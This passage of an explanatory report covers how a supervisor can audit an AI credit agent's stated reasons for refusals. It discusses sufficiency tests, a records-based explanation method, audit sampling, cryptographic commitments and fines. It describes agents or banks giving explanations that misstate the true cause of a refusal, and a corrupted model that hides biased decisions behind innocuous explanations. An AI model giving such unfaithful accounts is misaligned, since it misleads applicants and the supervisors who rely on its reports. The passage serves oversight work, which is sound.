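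### Checking reasons against past decisions

A supervisor who cannot submit test files may still have the decision records. Checking the reason given for a decision takes many records, but one is enough to confirm that the applicant's ratio was 48%, that nobody has altered the documents, and that the reply gives the logged model version.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures. Consistency is the chance that people who receive the same explanation also receive the same decision. Sufficiency covers everyone to whom the explanation applies, whatever explanation they received themselves:

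$$\text{sufficiency}(x) = \Pr\bigl(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x) \text{ is true of } x'\bigr)$$

Here *f* is the decision, *e*(*x*) is the explanation for applicant *x*, and *x′* is another applicant chosen at random from those it fits.

Consistency is a weak test of refusal letters, because everyone who receives one has been refused. Sufficiency is harder to satisfy. Suppose 1,000 applicants had debt ratios of about 48%, and 400 of them had recently missed a payment. If the agent behaved as it did in the bank's reruns, it refused 97% of those 400 and 10% of the other 600, or 448 in total. The reason "debt ratio above 45%" therefore has a sufficiency of only about 45% in this group, compared with 97% for "recent missed payment", a discrepancy the supervisor can find without running the agent.

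This check fails if the two facts nearly always occur together, because both reasons then pass, or if the reason is so specific that it fits nobody else. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study auditors who see only a random sample of decisions and their explanations. They prove that the number of cases the auditor needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population that an explanation covers. If an explanation covers one applicant in 10,000, a supervisor with 10,000 records can expect about one case to test it on.

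With many inputs, the share can be far smaller. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with *d* inputs in which a simple linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases it covers or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the population. For 20 inputs, that is about one case in 1.2 billion. The example is artificial, and they accept that some explanations of ordinary tabular data are broad enough to audit. But they conclude that applicants who pool their letters can never guarantee that the explanations are trustworthy and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

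A supervisor that can choose the test files avoids much of this problem, because it can create as many similar applicants as it needs. It could also require the bank to state whom each reason covers, for example "anyone with a missed payment in the past 12 months". The bank would then be making a claim that its own records could disprove.

### Explanations the supervisor computes itself

The supervisor can also use the records to compute an explanation and compare it with the bank's. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, propose a method that needs only recorded inputs and outputs. It fits one formula to all the decisions:

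$$C(x) \approx F\Bigl(\sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j) + G\Bigr)$$

- *C*(*x*) is the system's decision on file *x*.
- *J* is any selection of the facts in the file.
- $f_j(x_j)$ is the importance of fact *j* having the value $x_j$.
- *G* sets the prediction for someone who knows nothing about the file.
- *F* turns the total into a probability.

During training, the software hides facts at random, so the formula has to give a reasonable estimate from whatever facts remain. The most important fact is the one that would most help someone guess the decision.

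Rule of Thumb takes much less computing than SHAP or LIME, which run the model hundreds or thousands of times for each explanation. In a test on court cases, its first explanation took 1,160 seconds and each later one took less than 0.1 milliseconds, while SHAP took an average of 1,320 seconds per explanation.

Rawal and colleagues also used the method to repeat an audit of Amazon's product rankings. Outsiders cannot query Amazon's system, so auditors usually train a substitute model on its published listings and explain the substitute. Rawal and colleagues trained several substitutes with similar accuracy, and SHAP and LIME gave different explanations for each. Using their own method directly on the listings, they found that a product's ranking was linked to whether Amazon sold it, as well as to whether it was Amazon's own brand.

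The method can include facts that the system never received, so a supervisor with data on applicants' ethnicity could add that data to the bank's records. In each of ten tests on credit and criminal justice models designed to mislead explanation methods, the method ranked the hidden sensitive fact first more than 89% of the time. SHAP and LIME exceeded 5% only once.

However, the method measures what predicts a decision, not what causes it. If high debt and missed payments always occur together, they get equal importance even if the agent ignores debt. The importance of a missed payment is also the same for everyone who has one, so it describes the agent's average behaviour more than the decision on one applicant. A supervisor could use the method to find suspicious refusals among thousands, then order reruns for those.

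A regulator may sometimes have to check an explanation using only existing outputs. Rawal and colleagues read Article 74 of the EU AI Act as giving regulators access to outputs on fixed data, but not always the ability to obtain new outputs.

The datasets used to train the model may show where a pattern in its decisions came from, but not whether that pattern affected a particular refusal. With a copy of the model, the supervisor could run every test on its own machines and choose the comparison cases itself. Bordt and colleagues point out that even full access would not show which of several explanations is "correct". Such access would still let the supervisor, rather than the bank, decide what to measure.

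### How many accounts to audit

A supervisor doesn't have to check every account. Suppose a share *p* of the bank's accounts are false, an audit detects a falsehood with probability *d*, and the supervisor picks *n* accounts at random from a large number. The chance of finding at least one falsehood is

$$1 - (1 - pd)^n$$

If 5% of accounts are false and every audit of a false account succeeds, 59 audits give a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. If audits detect only half the falsehoods they examine, the chance falls to 78%:

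| Accounts that are false | Falsehoods an audit detects | Chance of finding one in 59 audits | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 95% | 59 |
| 5% | Half | 78% | 119 |
| 5% | One in ten | 26% | 598 |
| 1% | All | 45% | 299 |

Auditing 59 accounts at 300 reruns each takes only 17,700 runs of the agent. The bank must submit its accounts before it learns which ones the supervisor will audit. Otherwise, it could prepare those carefully and neglect the rest.

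Finding no false accounts is less reassuring when audits can miss them. If the supervisor finds none in 59 audits that would catch any falsehood, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the accounts are false. If its audits miss half the falsehoods, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10% are false. Unusually subtle falsehoods might escape every audit, however large the sample.

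Finding one false account does not identify the others. If 5% of 10,000 accounts were false, there would be 500 false accounts, and a sample of 59 would contain about three of them. The supervisor would need to look for similar cases or take a larger sample to learn how widespread the problem is.

Audits can also flag true accounts as false. If this happens to 2% of true accounts, a completely honest bank has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm in 59 audits. A supervisor should therefore repeat the tests with fresh runs before accusing anyone.

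### Proving that the bank followed the procedure

Tests on the agent are useful only if the bank submits the same agent that decides real applications. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to guarantee this for simpler models, without revealing the model to the applicant.

The bank first computes a short string, called a commitment, from the model's weights and publishes it before any applications arrive. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank cannot later produce different weights that match it.

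For each application, the bank then sends its decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the bank computed the explanation correctly from the committed weights, and it reveals nothing else about those weights. LIME uses randomly altered copies of the file. The bank and the applicant each contribute a random number to generate these copies, so neither can choose them to suit itself.

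Yadav and colleagues measured the costs on a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory. They compared standard LIME with BorderLIME, their adaptation of a method that first looks for a similar file with the opposite decision and explains the model's behaviour there:

| | Standard LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
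| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

The most demanding version of standard LIME took about 1.5 minutes. At 1.17 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 refusals would take the server about eight days. A bank could manage that, but the neural networks in these tests had only two layers of 16 units each, and the other models combined five or six decision trees. The results don't show that anyone could do this for a language model with billions of weights.

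A valid proof also doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to the model. If LIME's simple formula fits the model badly near the applicant's file, the proof still shows only that the bank computed the formula correctly. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot detect a corrupted model that makes biased decisions but produces innocuous-looking explanations. They suggest combining the system with a proof of how the bank trained the model.

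*ZKBoost* (2026) describes such proofs for XGBoost, a common type of credit model. They show that a model came from a particular dataset through a stated training procedure, while keeping both the data and the model secret. This would make it harder to tamper with the training. But if the dataset consists of biased past decisions, the bank can still produce a valid proof for a biased model.

A supervisor who can inspect the model in confidence has less need for a proof designed to keep the model secret. The commitment may be more useful, because it ties the bank to one model before anyone knows which refusals the supervisor will question. The bank would have to make a new commitment whenever the provider updated the model.

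### Penalties need a definition of "false"

Fines could make false accounts unprofitable, but the less likely the supervisor is to detect a false account, the larger the fine must be. Suppose each false account saves the bank €1,000 in complaints and compensation, and the supervisor audits 59 accounts out of 10,000. Each account then has a 0.59% chance of being audited, so the fine would have to exceed about €170,000 to cancel the expected gain. If audits detect only half of the false accounts they examine, the fine would have to exceed about €340,000.

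Fines work better against a bank that misleads systematically than against one that hides a single embarrassing refusal. If the bank gives 500 false accounts, it saves €500,000, but the supervisor has a 95% chance of finding at least one. A fine of about €530,000 for the whole practice would be enough to deter this.

The bank's lawyer would reply that nobody has defined a false explanation. The debt ratio did exceed the limit, the policy justifies a refusal, and some explanation method might well give the ratio a high score. If several explanations are equally correct, as Bordt and colleagues argue, the supervisor can hardly fine the bank for choosing one of them.

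This is a strong objection to fines for "unfaithful" explanations in general. The supervisor could avoid it by requiring specific claims and setting a test for each one in advance. Suppose the bank has to name a change that would probably have led to approval. The supervisor could treat the claim as false if the agent still refuses in more than 50 of 100 reruns with that change. "A debt ratio of 40%" would fail with 95 refusals, and "no missed payment" would pass with 10.

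A regulator's test has to match the claim the explanation makes. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with high debt or a missed payment, and an applicant has both. The bank could truthfully say that the debt was enough to refuse the applicant, but that explanation would fail a test of whether removing the debt reverses the decision, because the missed payment would still cause a refusal. The structured account would need separate fields for "enough to cause a refusal" and "enough to reverse it".

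Fines might also encourage banks to give accounts that are too vague to be false, so the supervisor would have to treat an answer that predicts nothing as a failure to answer. The supervisor would need a rule for honest mistakes too. A bank that passes on its agent's account without testing it may believe it is true, so a duty to test accounts before submitting them would be easier to enforce than a ban on lying.

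An independent evaluator could do much of this work instead of the bank by keeping a copy of the model, drawing the sample and running the tests. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg hope that an auditor with this kind of access could establish trust between the two sides. The supervisor should appoint the evaluator even if the bank pays, because a bank choosing its own evaluator would have reason to prefer a lenient one. Two competent evaluators might still disagree if they used different explanation methods. But if both measured how often the agent refuses the applicant when the missed payment is removed from the application, their results should match to within sampling error, and a supervisor could base a fine on such a measurement.
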